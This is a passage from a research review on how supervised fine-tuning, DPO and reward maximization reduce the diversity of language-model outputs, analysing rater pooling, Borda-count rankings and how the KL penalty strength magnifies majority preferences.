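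This comparison leaves out the base models, because they need special prompting to answer at all. To find out what SFT adds, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 base model themselves on about 950 general examples of instructions and answers, plus 30 metaphors to teach the format. None of the 30 involved the topics or images they would test. They then asked the tuned model 100 times for a metaphor about each of five topics: time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. For every topic except hope, one metaphor was clearly the most common, such as a river for time.

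Next they added one metaphor per topic to the training data and trained again. When the added metaphor used the image the model already used most, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%. When it used the sixth most common image, the share stayed between 1% and 12%. They also tried food metaphors that the model would never have produced, such as time as a sandwich. The model didn't learn any of them, and 48% of its metaphors about time still used a river.

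From this they conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up suggests that repetition can do more than that, because the model picked up the implausible time metaphor from five to seven copies. Seven copies is a lot in a dataset of under a thousand examples, but a verbal habit shared by Think's two teachers would probably recur thousands of times in 2.3 million. So the experiment shows that pretraining makes some patterns much easier to bring out than others, but it doesn't rule out that SFT data can create new ones by repetition.

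The base models provide more direct evidence. They produced fairly varied metaphors when given only a sentence to complete. When Fortier and colleagues put "Sure! Happy to help." before the sentence, the Llama base model compared time to a river in 87% of cases, and the Olmo 3 base model compared it to a thief in 85%. The concentration was weaker for other topics, and the most common metaphor sometimes differed between a base model and its tuned versions. A base model therefore seems to contain several metaphors that could become dominant, and the prompt or the fine-tuning data helps determine which one does.

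As in Sorensen and colleagues' tests, a base model's measured diversity depends on the prompt. A before-and-after comparison could therefore count the switch to a chatbot's voice as a loss of diversity caused by SFT. Measuring the base model under a few different prompts and reporting the range would help guard against this error. Even with this precaution, tuning may already have influenced the base model. Qwen3's base model converged with less prompting than the others, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more instruction-and-answer text.

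Five metaphor topics are also very different from political or religious views. Minority opinions may behave like unusual metaphors, but nobody has shown that here. Even where a preference comes from pretraining, preference tuning can strengthen it, for instance if raters favour text that sounds familiar.

### The case against DPO

In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion and attributes the loss of diversity to DPO. The main evidence comes from Zephyr, a chatbot built from the Mistral 7B base model by SFT and then DPO (β = 0.1). Liu sampled ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions from each of the three checkpoints, and grouped answers into the same cluster if they shared enough pairs of adjacent letters. The share of questions whose ten answers all fell into one cluster was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO.

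Those percentages correspond to zero, three and eight questions. Three were lost at SFT and five more at DPO, so the evidence that DPO reduces diversity more than SFT is a difference of two questions. The average number of clusters per question is a more stable measure, and it fell from 9.28 to 8.63 at SFT and to 8.01 at DPO. By that measure, both stages reduced diversity slightly and by about the same amount.

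Liu also measured each checkpoint's entropy, or uncertainty, over the next token (a word or piece of a word). It fell from 1.175 to 1.055 at SFT and then to 0.776 at DPO, a drop more than twice as large. The share of the diversity loss attributable to DPO therefore depends on which of the three measures is used, even within one chain of models. A model can have low entropy at each token and still produce different answers, because small differences early in a response change what follows. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a 2024 workshop paper, had already reported that SFT and reward-based training affect these two kinds of diversity differently.

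Liu found almost no collapse on the Tülu 3 chain. The average number of clusters fell from 9.46 to 9.02 at SFT, then rose to 9.31 after DPO and reinforcement learning. Yet the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 SFT model is among those Fortier and colleagues describe as strongly convergent.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of that last contradiction comes from what counts as the same answer. Two paraphrases have similar embeddings but may share few letter pairs, so Liu's method treats them as different. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, Liu found that an aligned model's answers formed a single cluster for 40% of questions when compared by letter pairs and for 79% when compared by embeddings. The prompts also differ, because Fortier and colleagues used open-ended ones that earlier researchers had picked for their tendency to draw similar answers from models. A similarity of 0.7 is also hard to interpret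 without a base model or a group of people for comparison, since responses about the same thing will be somewhat similar anyway.

The evidence from embeddings is inconclusive. In another of Liu's tests, the share of single-cluster questions was 78% with one embedding model and 92% with another, but the two models' cluster counts for individual questions were almost uncorrelated (0.03). This looks more like a reason for caution than the independent confirmation Liu takes it to be, because collapse is common under both models but the results differ on where it happens.

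Answer length and temperature also affect measured diversity. When Liu raised the limit on answers from 40 to 200 tokens, the single-cluster rate on 50 questions fell from 32% to 8%. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 lowered it from 62% to 38%. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, while the other studies used 1.0. For a one-word answer, a temperature of 0.6 turns a 60–40 split into 66–34 and an 80–20 split into 91–9, so it exaggerates any preference a checkpoint already has. Karouzos and colleagues found that the base model's diversity was 11% lower at 0.6 than at its recommended settings. That difference is too small to explain a 62% loss at SFT, but it could matter for the smaller changes at later stages.

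Other differences between the models are probably real. Karouzos and colleagues' study and Liu's both use TruthfulQA. On those questions, Think lost the most diversity at SFT and Instruct at DPO, while Zephyr, measured by cluster count, lost about the same amount at each stage. The two studies use different measures, but Think and Instruct differ under the same measure, so the stage at which the most diversity is lost does depend on the pipeline.

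On open-ended prompts, the studies agree more than their headline results suggest. Instruct's 23% average loss of diversity at DPO comes mainly from summarization, maths, code reasoning and TruthfulQA. On stories, everyday requests and contested values, SFT accounts for most of its loss, which fits what Fortier and colleagues saw. For prompts where minority views are at stake, SFT and pretraining are therefore serious alternatives to both pooling and reward maximization as explanations for the loss.

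*Value Drifts* (2025) supports this with a measure closer to viewpoints, the stances that models take during post-training. It reports that SFT sets these stances and that DPO and similar methods barely move them when trained on widely used preference datasets. The preferred and rejected responses in those datasets differ little in the values they express. The formula for the exact optimum predicts the same result when there is no reward gap between viewpoints. On synthetic data with a wide gap in values, preference tuning did override the stances set by SFT. A developer can therefore get a first idea of the risk by checking how often the preferred response favours one side.

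### When the loss does fall at preference tuning

Even if diversity is lost at SFT, the pooling of raters or the maximization of reward could still be the cause. Think learned from the answers of two models that reinforcement learning had already shaped, and some of Instruct's SFT data came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had tuned on human preferences. A model that imitates a teacher with less varied answers starts out with less varied answers itself, so the loss appears at SFT even though the teacher's preference tuning caused it. Fine-tuning on text that people wrote would avoid this problem.

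Released pipelines also run their stages in a fixed order, so the method, the data and the position in the sequence all change together. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) separates these factors by training three base models along five post-training paths, with eleven different mixtures of data on each. Averaged over all five paths, its measure of amplification was positive for all three models on questions about political parties that the training covered. Because of this averaging, the amplification can't be attributed to any one method, but the design is the right one for that question.

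The source of the preference labels also matters. Kirk and colleagues used human comparisons, so disagreement between people could have contributed to the loss of diversity they found. Zephyr's labels came from GPT-4. A single model can label inconsistently, and its own training may have given it a majority's preferences, but Zephyr's training did not pool the labels of a group of disagreeing raters.

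With human raters, the timing of a loss is weak evidence of which of the two causes produced it. A model might give the grieving user the secular reply half the time after SFT and 98% of the time after DPO. With β at 0.1, a 60–40 pooled preference is enough to produce this change. If 60 raters always chose the secular reply and 40 never did, pooling and sharpening both contributed. If all 100 raters wavered, each choosing it 60% of the time, giving each rater a separate reward would have changed nothing, and sharpening alone caused the loss. The same change could also occur with β at 1 if 98 raters always chose the secular reply and two never did. The model would then match the raters exactly, and pooling alone would explain why the two lost their reply. The checkpoints before and after DPO would look the same in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires a record of who made each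 judgment and new training runs that change the reward and β separately.

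## Measuring what is lost when disagreeing raters share one reward

When there are only two kinds of answer, pooling raters preserves the split in their preferences, as it did for the replies to the grieving user. Critics of preference tuning often blame the averaging of raters for the loss of minority views. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, describes a case where 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer nuanced caveats, and argues that a model trained on the averaged preferences will optimize for directness. Pooling alone would preserve this 60–40 split, and only strong maximization would make the minority's answer rare.

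Pooling can do more damage when there are three or more possible responses, because it can rank a minority's favourite below a response that is nobody's favourite. Optimizing the reward less strongly can't correct that ranking.

### How a pooled reward ranks responses

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when raters differ in ways the training data doesn't record, Bradley-Terry rewards fitted to their pooled judgments rank the possible responses to a prompt by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of judgments it wins against each of the other responses, averaged over those responses.

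The theorem describes an ideal case with unlimited data, an equal chance of comparison for every pair of responses, and a reward model that can give each response any score without affecting the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also include a small penalty on large rewards, because without it a response that won every comparison would have an infinite reward.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for cases where the best-fitting rewards are finite. Training adjusts the reward of a response y until no further change improves the fit. At that point:

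Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)]))

Here z is a randomly drawn competing response. The left side is how often raters chose y, and the right side is how often the fitted model predicts they would. Raising r(y) always raises the right side, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward.

The equation is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it back to Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry, who assumed that a single set of rewards had generated the judgments. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it covers raters who disagree. The result also covers DPO. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the factor by which DPO raises or lowers each response's probability follows the same order.

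Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses before training, which changes how the raters' preferences combine. According to Halpern and colleagues, the rewards then rank responses by how many head-to-head majorities they win (the Copeland rule), so a 51% majority counts as much as a unanimous one.

### When nobody's favourite beats a minority's favourite

Suppose 60% of raters rank response A first, C second and B last, while the other 40% rank B first, C second and A last. Everyone's second choice is C. If raters always answer according to their ranking and all pairs are equally common, the pooled data looks like this:

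| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.27 |
| C | 40% | 60% | – | 50% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 40% | 40% | −0.27 |

If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the exact optimum at β = 1 is 42.7% A, 32.5% C and 24.8% B. At β = 0.1 it is 93.4% A, 6.2% C and 0.4% B. Raising β brings the shares closer together and lowering it pushes A towards 100%, but no β puts B above C, even though B is the first choice of 40% of the raters and C is the first choice of none.

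Pooling the raters causes this reversal. Suppose each group has its own reward, for example 1 for its first choice, 0 for its second and −1 for its last. Tuning one model per group at β = 1 and mixing their outputs 60 to 40 gives 43.5% A, 32.0% B and 24.5% C. B stays ahead of C at any β below about 2.5, which is far above the values developers use. How rare B becomes, however, depends on β. Lowering β alone cuts the pooled model's share of B from 24.8% to 0.4%.

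The reversal is a large loss if the model should reflect people's first choices, but it is not a loss if majorities should decide each comparison, because 60% of raters prefer C to B. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable compromises, which critics see as a bias towards bland responses.

A third possible target is the response with the highest average value to raters, but the rankings aren't enough to identify it. If everyone values their first, second and third choices at 3, 2 and 1, the averages are 2.2 for A, 2 for C and 1.8 for B. If the minority values B at 10 instead, B's average rises to 4.6, the highest, but nobody's ranking changes. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, comparisons can't identify average value. They also prove that a pooled reward ranks responses correctly by average value when the differences between raters act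 like random noise that is equally large for every response.

In this example the order is A, C, B however often each response appears in comparisons. In other cases the order depends on how often each one appears. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equal-sized groups and three responses, where raising one response's share of the comparison candidates from 2% to 4% swaps the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also calculated Borda rankings for 1,519 Pew survey questions from estimated group preferences. For 306 of them, changing how often each option appeared could change the ranking, and for 136 it could change the winner.

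One of those questions asked Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. With equal sampling, Borda count put "not too likely" first, although each political group ranked it second or third. This result was calculated from survey answers, not measured in a trained model, but it suggests that cases like C aren't contrived.

### Different populations behind the same labels

Unlike the three-response example, real preference data usually doesn't show what each group of raters wants. Suppose raters choose A over B in 66% of judgments. Each rater might pick A 66% of the time. Or 70% of raters might favour A and 30% favour B, with everyone picking their favourite 90% of the time, which also gives 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%. The fitted reward gap is about 0.66 either way, so for any given β, training leads to the same policy in both cases.

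If the target is the overall 66–34 mix, a single reward represents it perfectly in both populations. If the target is for each person to get the response they usually prefer, pooling does no harm to the wavering raters, because they all usually prefer the same response. In the divided population, the shared reward ranks A above B even for the 30% who favour B.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from inconsistency or hidden indifference. The choices reveal the average preference on a question, but many combinations of the three fit the same average. For example, if 32% of raters always choose A and the other 68% have no preference and pick at random, A gets 66% of the choices even though nobody prefers B.

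| Population | Chooses A | Two different raters disagree | A rater contradicts an earlier answer | Takes a "no preference" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wavering: everyone picks A 66% of the time | 66% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Divided: 70–30, each 90% consistent | 66% | 45% | 18% | 0% |
| Indifferent: 32% want A, 68% don't mind | 66% | 45% | 34% | 68% |

Asking each rater the same question more than once distinguishes the wavering raters from the divided ones. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which different raters disagree, minus the rate at which raters contradict themselves, equals half the variance in raters' average choices, scored from −1 (always B) to +1 (always A). This difference is zero for the wavering population and 27 percentage points for the divided one. Because it doesn't measure indifference, raters also need an option to say they have no preference.

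Recording who made each judgment helps even if nobody answers the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues use pairs of judgments by the same person to estimate how much rewards vary between raters. They prove that most practical estimation methods can't do this from anonymous data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes in its discussion of DPO that richer questions also help. In the three-response example, asking each rater to rank all three responses would reveal the two groups, because only two of the six possible rankings would appear.

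Rater identities are not always needed. In a toy experiment, *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) recovered the preferences of two kinds of rater from anonymous comparisons, using a model that correctly assumed there were two. This can work when there are several responses, because disagreement can leave a pattern that no single reward fits. In the three-response example, raters chose A over B and A over C 60% of the time each, but the fitted rewards predict 63% and 57%. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the closest match to the pooled preferences that a single reward allows, so no single reward would remove this mismatch.

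Such a misfit suggests that raters disagree but does not prove it. Identical raters who each chose at those 60% rates would produce the same misfit, because their choices would not follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reports that even when every rater follows the model, different mixtures of raters can sometimes produce the same comparisons. With a single pair of responses, as in the 66% example, there is no pattern across pairs that could reveal disagreement.

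### Repeating judgments and fitting rewards by group

An experimenter who wants to know how much pooling could matter should first have raters judge some of the same pairs again a few days later, with their earlier answers hidden, the responses in the opposite order and a "no preference" option. Other raters should judge those pairs too. Subtracting the rate at which raters contradict themselves from the rate at which they disagree with each other gives the part of the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between raters.

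One repeat on each of 1,000 questions is enough to estimate the average gap to within a few percentage points. Estimating the gap for a single question takes many more repeats. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 anonymous judgments per question and up to 64 repeats, plus the same number of answers with an option to abstain. Only all three kinds of data together reliably distinguished noise, lasting disagreement and indifference.

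If the delay between sessions is too short, raters may remember their earlier answers and seem more consistent than they are, which exaggerates lasting disagreement. With a long delay, some raters may change their minds, and that change will be measured as noise.

The next step is to fit a reward to each group and check whether these rewards predict new judgments better than a pooled one. The groups could come from a survey taken beforehand or the raters' answers to a separate set of questions. In the divided population, the average prediction error (log loss) on new judgments would fall from 0.64 with the pooled reward to 0.33 with the correct group rewards. In the wavering population, it would stay at 0.64. Splitting the raters at random into groups of the same sizes is a useful control. If random groups improve the predictions as much as the real ones do, the improvement is not evidence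 of disagreement.

Siththaranjan and colleagues made this kind of comparison on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged which response was more helpful and others judged which was less harmful. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments predicted new ones correctly 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a model trained on both kinds. They also tested pairs in which one response complied with a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The reward model trained only on harmlessness scored that response higher in 3.7% of pairs, and the pooled model did so in 25.1%. The pooled model therefore did worse on both criteria. But the raters were following different instructions, so the result doesn't show how much people given the same instructions would differ.

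Estimating average value requires repeated comparisons from each rater, even when the groups don't matter. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, study this problem for raters who each follow the Bradley-Terry model. One comparison per rater lets us estimate a response's average probability of winning, but the response that wins more often can have the lower average value, because the logistic curve flattens for strong preferences. They prove that the number of repeats needed for each person and task grows with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average value to be detected. Averaging the usual constrained estimates requires a number that grows with 1/Δ². Public data often has far fewer comparisons per person than these methods need. The January 2024 release from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors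 compare models, had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

Shirali and colleagues measured how much accuracy a reward model loses by ignoring groups of raters. They simulated three kinds of rater, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. A model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. One trained only on labels that all three kinds of rater agreed on reached 93.9%. The gain is modest given how sharply the raters disagreed, and removing the disputed labels probably also removed some noise.

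### Reward models on disputed pairs

In theory, a pooled reward at least shows how divided raters are on a pair of responses, because a closer split gives a smaller gap between their rewards. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether trained reward models behave this way.

Researchers obtained the individual raters' judgments for two datasets that had previously been public only with those judgments combined. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Raters disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then trained reward models from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and recorded each model's confidence in the response it scored higher.

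| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Raters disagreed | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |

Training on every rater's label instead of the majority's made the models less confident overall, but it barely helped them distinguish disputed pairs from agreed ones. With unlimited data and unrestricted scores, disputed pairs would have smaller reward gaps than agreed ones, so the Borda theorem doesn't explain this result. These models had to predict rewards for pairs they had never seen, and apparently they couldn't predict from the text which pairs people would disagree about. Real reward models can therefore lose information about disagreement that an ideal pooled reward would keep.

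Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the size of the reward gap could identify disputed pairs. Given one disputed and one agreed pair drawn at random, guessing identifies the disputed one half the time. The Bradley-Terry models identified it 44% to 49% of the time. Two larger reward models from other developers, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did no better on MultiPref. Models that predict a spread of scores for each response reached 55% to 65%, so the text contains some signs that raters will disagree. These were 2024 models, but the 2025 study *Artificial Hivemind*, mentioned earlier, found a related weakness on closely rated replies.

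### Forced choices and acceptable answers

Asking raters to pick a winner also hides whether they would have accepted the loser. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses and was judged by three people. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. The researchers give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people would accept 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia, but a method that keeps only one winner discards one of these answers.

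Participants accepted 65% of all the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more responses with majority support, which is close to the 79% observed. The 79% therefore shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it isn't evidence that the discarded answers belong to distinct cultural perspectives. Chua and colleagues rely on participants' written explanations for that claim.

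They also did not train a reward model. They attribute the loss to the way feedback is combined, but much of what they describe is an optimization effect in the terms used here. Their calculation keeps only the most accepted response, as maximization does when the penalty for leaving the reference policy is very weak. A reward fitted to the acceptance rates would score the runner-up close to the winner.

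Forced choices can still distort the reward. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that people may be unable to choose because neither option matters to them, or because two of their own strong priorities conflict. A forced choice records both situations as an ordinary preference. In their simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn what they wanted.

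Discarding ties causes a similar problem. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena were most common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21% among the closest pairs, and that leaving them out made preferences look stronger than they were. Suppose 48 raters prefer A, 32 prefer B and 20 are undecided. Dropping the undecided raters gives a 60–40 split and a reward gap of 0.41. Counting each undecided rater as half a vote for each side gives 58–42 and a gap of 0.32.

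### How much of the disagreement is noise

Measuring this loss matters only if raters actually hold preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that they often don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that many others form an opinion on the spot, influenced by the wording. If most disagreement between raters came from such answers, pooling would be the right response, and giving each group its own reward would fit noise.

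Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who had scored the same or nearly the same material more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations about contested topics, scores out of 100 differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such cases. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time. The researchers examined 44 inconsistent PRISM cases with identical text and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25.

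The 25 cases are a majority only of those chosen for being inconsistent. In both datasets, most repeated scores were fairly close. Measuring what share of disagreement is noise would also require comparing these rates with how much different people disagreed about the same items.

In a small study for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated their pairwise judgments after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all raters were equally consistent, each would pick their favourite 80% of the time. This is a lot of noise, but it leaves room for lasting disagreement. With raters like these, a pooled share of 66% could come from a population divided 77 to 23, or equally from raters who nearly all lean the same way on some questions and waver on others. The raters were less consistent when their original preference was slight, so the researchers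 tested their models only on strong preferences.

The evidence that disagreement reflects taste does not show that each rater's preferences are stable. Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of disputed pairs and concluded that more than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an ambiguous request. Errors in the responses played a part in 14% of cases in one dataset and 24% in the other. But the researchers inferred these causes from the text without asking the raters again, so they could not check whether someone who preferred the shorter answer would still prefer it a week later.

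Removing inconsistent raters is still a choice about whose judgments count. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Raters who disagree consistently don't necessarily have different values. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will give the same ratings when asked again, so their disagreement will look lasting, even though clearer instructions might remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues note that in most widely used preference datasets the same person rarely rates the same output twice, so nobody can calculate how much of the disagreement lasts.

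## Calculating how reward maximization magnifies a majority

Measuring how much of the raters' disagreement is real requires repeated judgments, which few datasets contain. Sharpening is much easier to calculate. With two possible responses, the exact optimum depends only on the raters' pooled split, the reference policy and β.

### From the raters' odds to the model's odds

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof that the exact optimum really does maximize the training objective. If π* stands for the exact optimum, the objective for a single prompt equals:

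average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*. A perfectly trained model therefore matches π*, even if π* gives the same response nearly every time.

Let p be the share of pooled judgments that favour response a over response b. With enough data, Bradley-Terry training sets the reward gap between them to log(p/(1 − p)), which is the log-odds of the raters' preference. Putting that gap into the exact optimum and taking logarithms gives:

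log[π*(a)/π*(b)] = log[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + (1/β) · log[p/(1 − p)]

The tuned model's log-odds equal the reference policy's log-odds plus 1/β times the raters' log-odds. Multiplying log-odds by 1/β raises the odds to the power 1/β, which is the tenth power when β = 0.1.

Slocum and colleagues prove an equivalent formula and apply it to an 80% majority at β = 0.1. The raters' odds are 4 to 1, and the formula raises them to the tenth power, which gives 1,048,576 to 1. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the tuned model gives the majority's response 99.9999% of the time and the other about once in a million responses.

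The table shows how often the exact optimum gives the more popular of two responses, again with an even reference policy.

| Raters who prefer it | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

At β = 0.1, any majority above about 55.5% pushes the other response's probability below 10%. At β = 0.01, a majority of 50.6% is enough.

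This can happen without a conflict of viewpoints, as the example of the ten secular replies showed. If there are only two phrasings and every rater prefers the first 55% of the time, the exact optimum at β = 0.1 uses the first 88% of the time. The 55% might even be due to chance. If 100 raters each picked a phrasing by tossing a coin, one phrasing or the other would get at least 55 votes 37% of the time.

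Slocum and colleagues expect raters to split almost evenly between two synonyms, but write that the exact optimum would still produce one of them nearly all the time. That is true at β = 0.01, where a 51–49 split becomes 98–2. At β = 0.1 the same split becomes only 60–40, and an exactly even split does not change the reference policy's odds at any β. Slocum and colleagues also point to academic writing, where words that ChatGPT uses unusually often became far more common after its release. Sharpening could have made those words common in ChatGPT's output, but so could the fine-tuning data.

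With more than two responses, the log-odds formula still holds for each pair if the fitted reward gap replaces the raters' log-odds. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage as the best way to reduce income inequality, and 20%, 15% and 10% choose the other three options. If a single set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits everyone's comparisons, the exact optimum raises each share to the power 1/β. With an even reference policy and β = 0.1, the minimum wage gets 99.996% of the probability.

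The shortcut of raising first-choice shares to a power fails when no single reward fits. In the earlier example with three responses, C was nobody's first choice, so the shortcut would give it 0%, but the pooled model gave it 32.5% at β = 1.

### When magnifying a majority helps

If 80% of raters pick the right answer to a factual question and 20% make a mistake, a model that is right 99.9999% of the time is better than one that is right 80% of the time. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge this benefit. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in HH-RLHF, the dataset for their main chat experiments, and they note that much of this may be random error. When disagreement is error, strong maximization works like a majority vote. But the reward gap is the same whether the 20% made a mistake or wanted a religious reply, so the formula magnifies both majorities equally.

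Even on questions with a right answer, the most popular method may not work. Slocum and colleagues imagine a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. At β = 0.1, a model at the exact optimum would try coordinates about once in 59 attempts.

They also tested the prediction that preference tuning should make a model overconfident. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at β = 0.1, then measured the probabilities it gave to the options in two multiple-choice tests, TruthfulQA and MMLU. Those probabilities matched the model's accuracy less well than before DPO. The training followed the Zephyr recipe, which uses labels from GPT-4, so disagreement between human raters can't have caused the overconfidence. The formula plausibly explains it, but worse calibration doesn't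 show that the model reached the exact optimum.

### Whether the KL penalty is to blame

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) gave an earlier account of collapse in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. They start from a model trained without a KL penalty, which at its optimum gives only the highest-scoring response. They stress that this is not a failure to explore, and that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

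They then show that adding the KL penalty turns the problem into Bayesian inference, which updates a prior belief using new evidence. The reference policy is the prior and exp(reward/β) is the evidence. The log-odds formula above has exactly this form because it adds the weight of the evidence to the prior log-odds.

In this comparison, with a β as small as 0.1, an 80–20 split among raters counts as ten independent pieces of evidence, each favouring the majority's response by 4 to 1. That would be sensible for ten witnesses to the same fact, but it makes little sense when one group of raters simply wants something else.

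Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. They also say their theory offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as β, which strongly affects how much diversity survives. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) goes further, with a proof that the penalty prevents collapse. The proof correctly shows that every response with some probability under the reference policy keeps some probability at the optimum, but that probability may be only one in a million.

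Xiao and colleagues blame the penalty. They ask what a developer would have to add to the average reward for the optimal policy to match the raters' shares, assuming that Bradley-Terry rewards describe the raters correctly. They prove that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, the only answer is the policy's entropy with a weight of exactly 1. Entropy, written H(π), is the average of −log π and is highest when all responses are equally likely. The KL penalty contains an entropy term as well:

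−β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β · H(π) + β · average of log π₀(y | x)

It therefore differs from the matching term in two ways. The weight on entropy is β instead of 1, and the second term rewards the policy for giving responses that are already likely under the reference policy.

Xiao and colleagues fix β at 1 in their main argument, which removes the first difference. The bias they call "preference collapse" then comes entirely from the reference policy, regardless of which response is more popular. If 60% of raters prefer the secular reply to the grieving user but the reference policy gives it 10% of the time, the exact optimum at β = 1 gives it 14% of the time. If the reference policy never gives it, the tuned model won't either. Xiao and colleagues describe preference collapse as a disregard for minority preferences, but in this example the tuned model underrepresents the majority's preference.

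As evidence that this happens in practice, they sampled two responses to each of many prompts and compared their probabilities under Llama-2-7B, the reference policy. One response was often far more probable than the other, while a reward model's preferences between them were much more even. They suspect that the large gaps in probability come from differences in length. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if each token has a probability of one half, a 40-token response is about a million times less probable than a 20-token one.

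Such ratios are a poor measure of each viewpoint's share. A model could put half its probability on one short secular reply and spread the other half evenly over a million longer religious ones. The secular reply would then be a million times as likely as any single religious reply, even though each viewpoint has a 50% share.

Xiao and colleagues discuss sharpening from a small β separately, in an appendix. They note that at β = 0.1, a response preferred by more than 70% of raters gets over 99% of the probability. (With an even reference policy, 61.3% is enough.) But they add that dividing by β may correct the scale of a badly fitted reward, in which case the division would have a relatively minor effect.

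Their experiments can't show how large that effect is, because they divided the rewards by β before measuring the distance between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's. At β = 0.1, an 80–20 preference therefore becomes a target of 99.9999%, and a model that gives the majority's response that often scores perfectly. With standard RLHF on Llama-2-7B, the distance was 2.23 at β = 1 and 1.53 at β = 0.1, so stronger optimization seemed to match preferences better. This distance reflects the influence of the reference policy, not sharpening.

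Changing the penalty's strength shows that, up to β = 1, the penalty reduces rather than causes the collapse produced by reward maximization. With an even reference policy and an 80–20 split among raters, the minority's response gets no probability without a penalty, 0.0001% at β = 0.1, 6% at β = 0.5 and 20% at β = 1. At β = 2 it gets 33%, which is more than the minority's share of raters.

Xiao and colleagues are right that the reference term interferes with matching the raters' preferences. When the reference policy is uneven, no single β matches the raters on every prompt. If 60% of raters prefer the secular reply and the reference policy gives it 30% of the time, a β of about 0.32 happens to reproduce the 60% split. If the reference policy gives it 70% of the time, no β does, because weak optimization leaves the rate near 70% and stronger optimization raises it.

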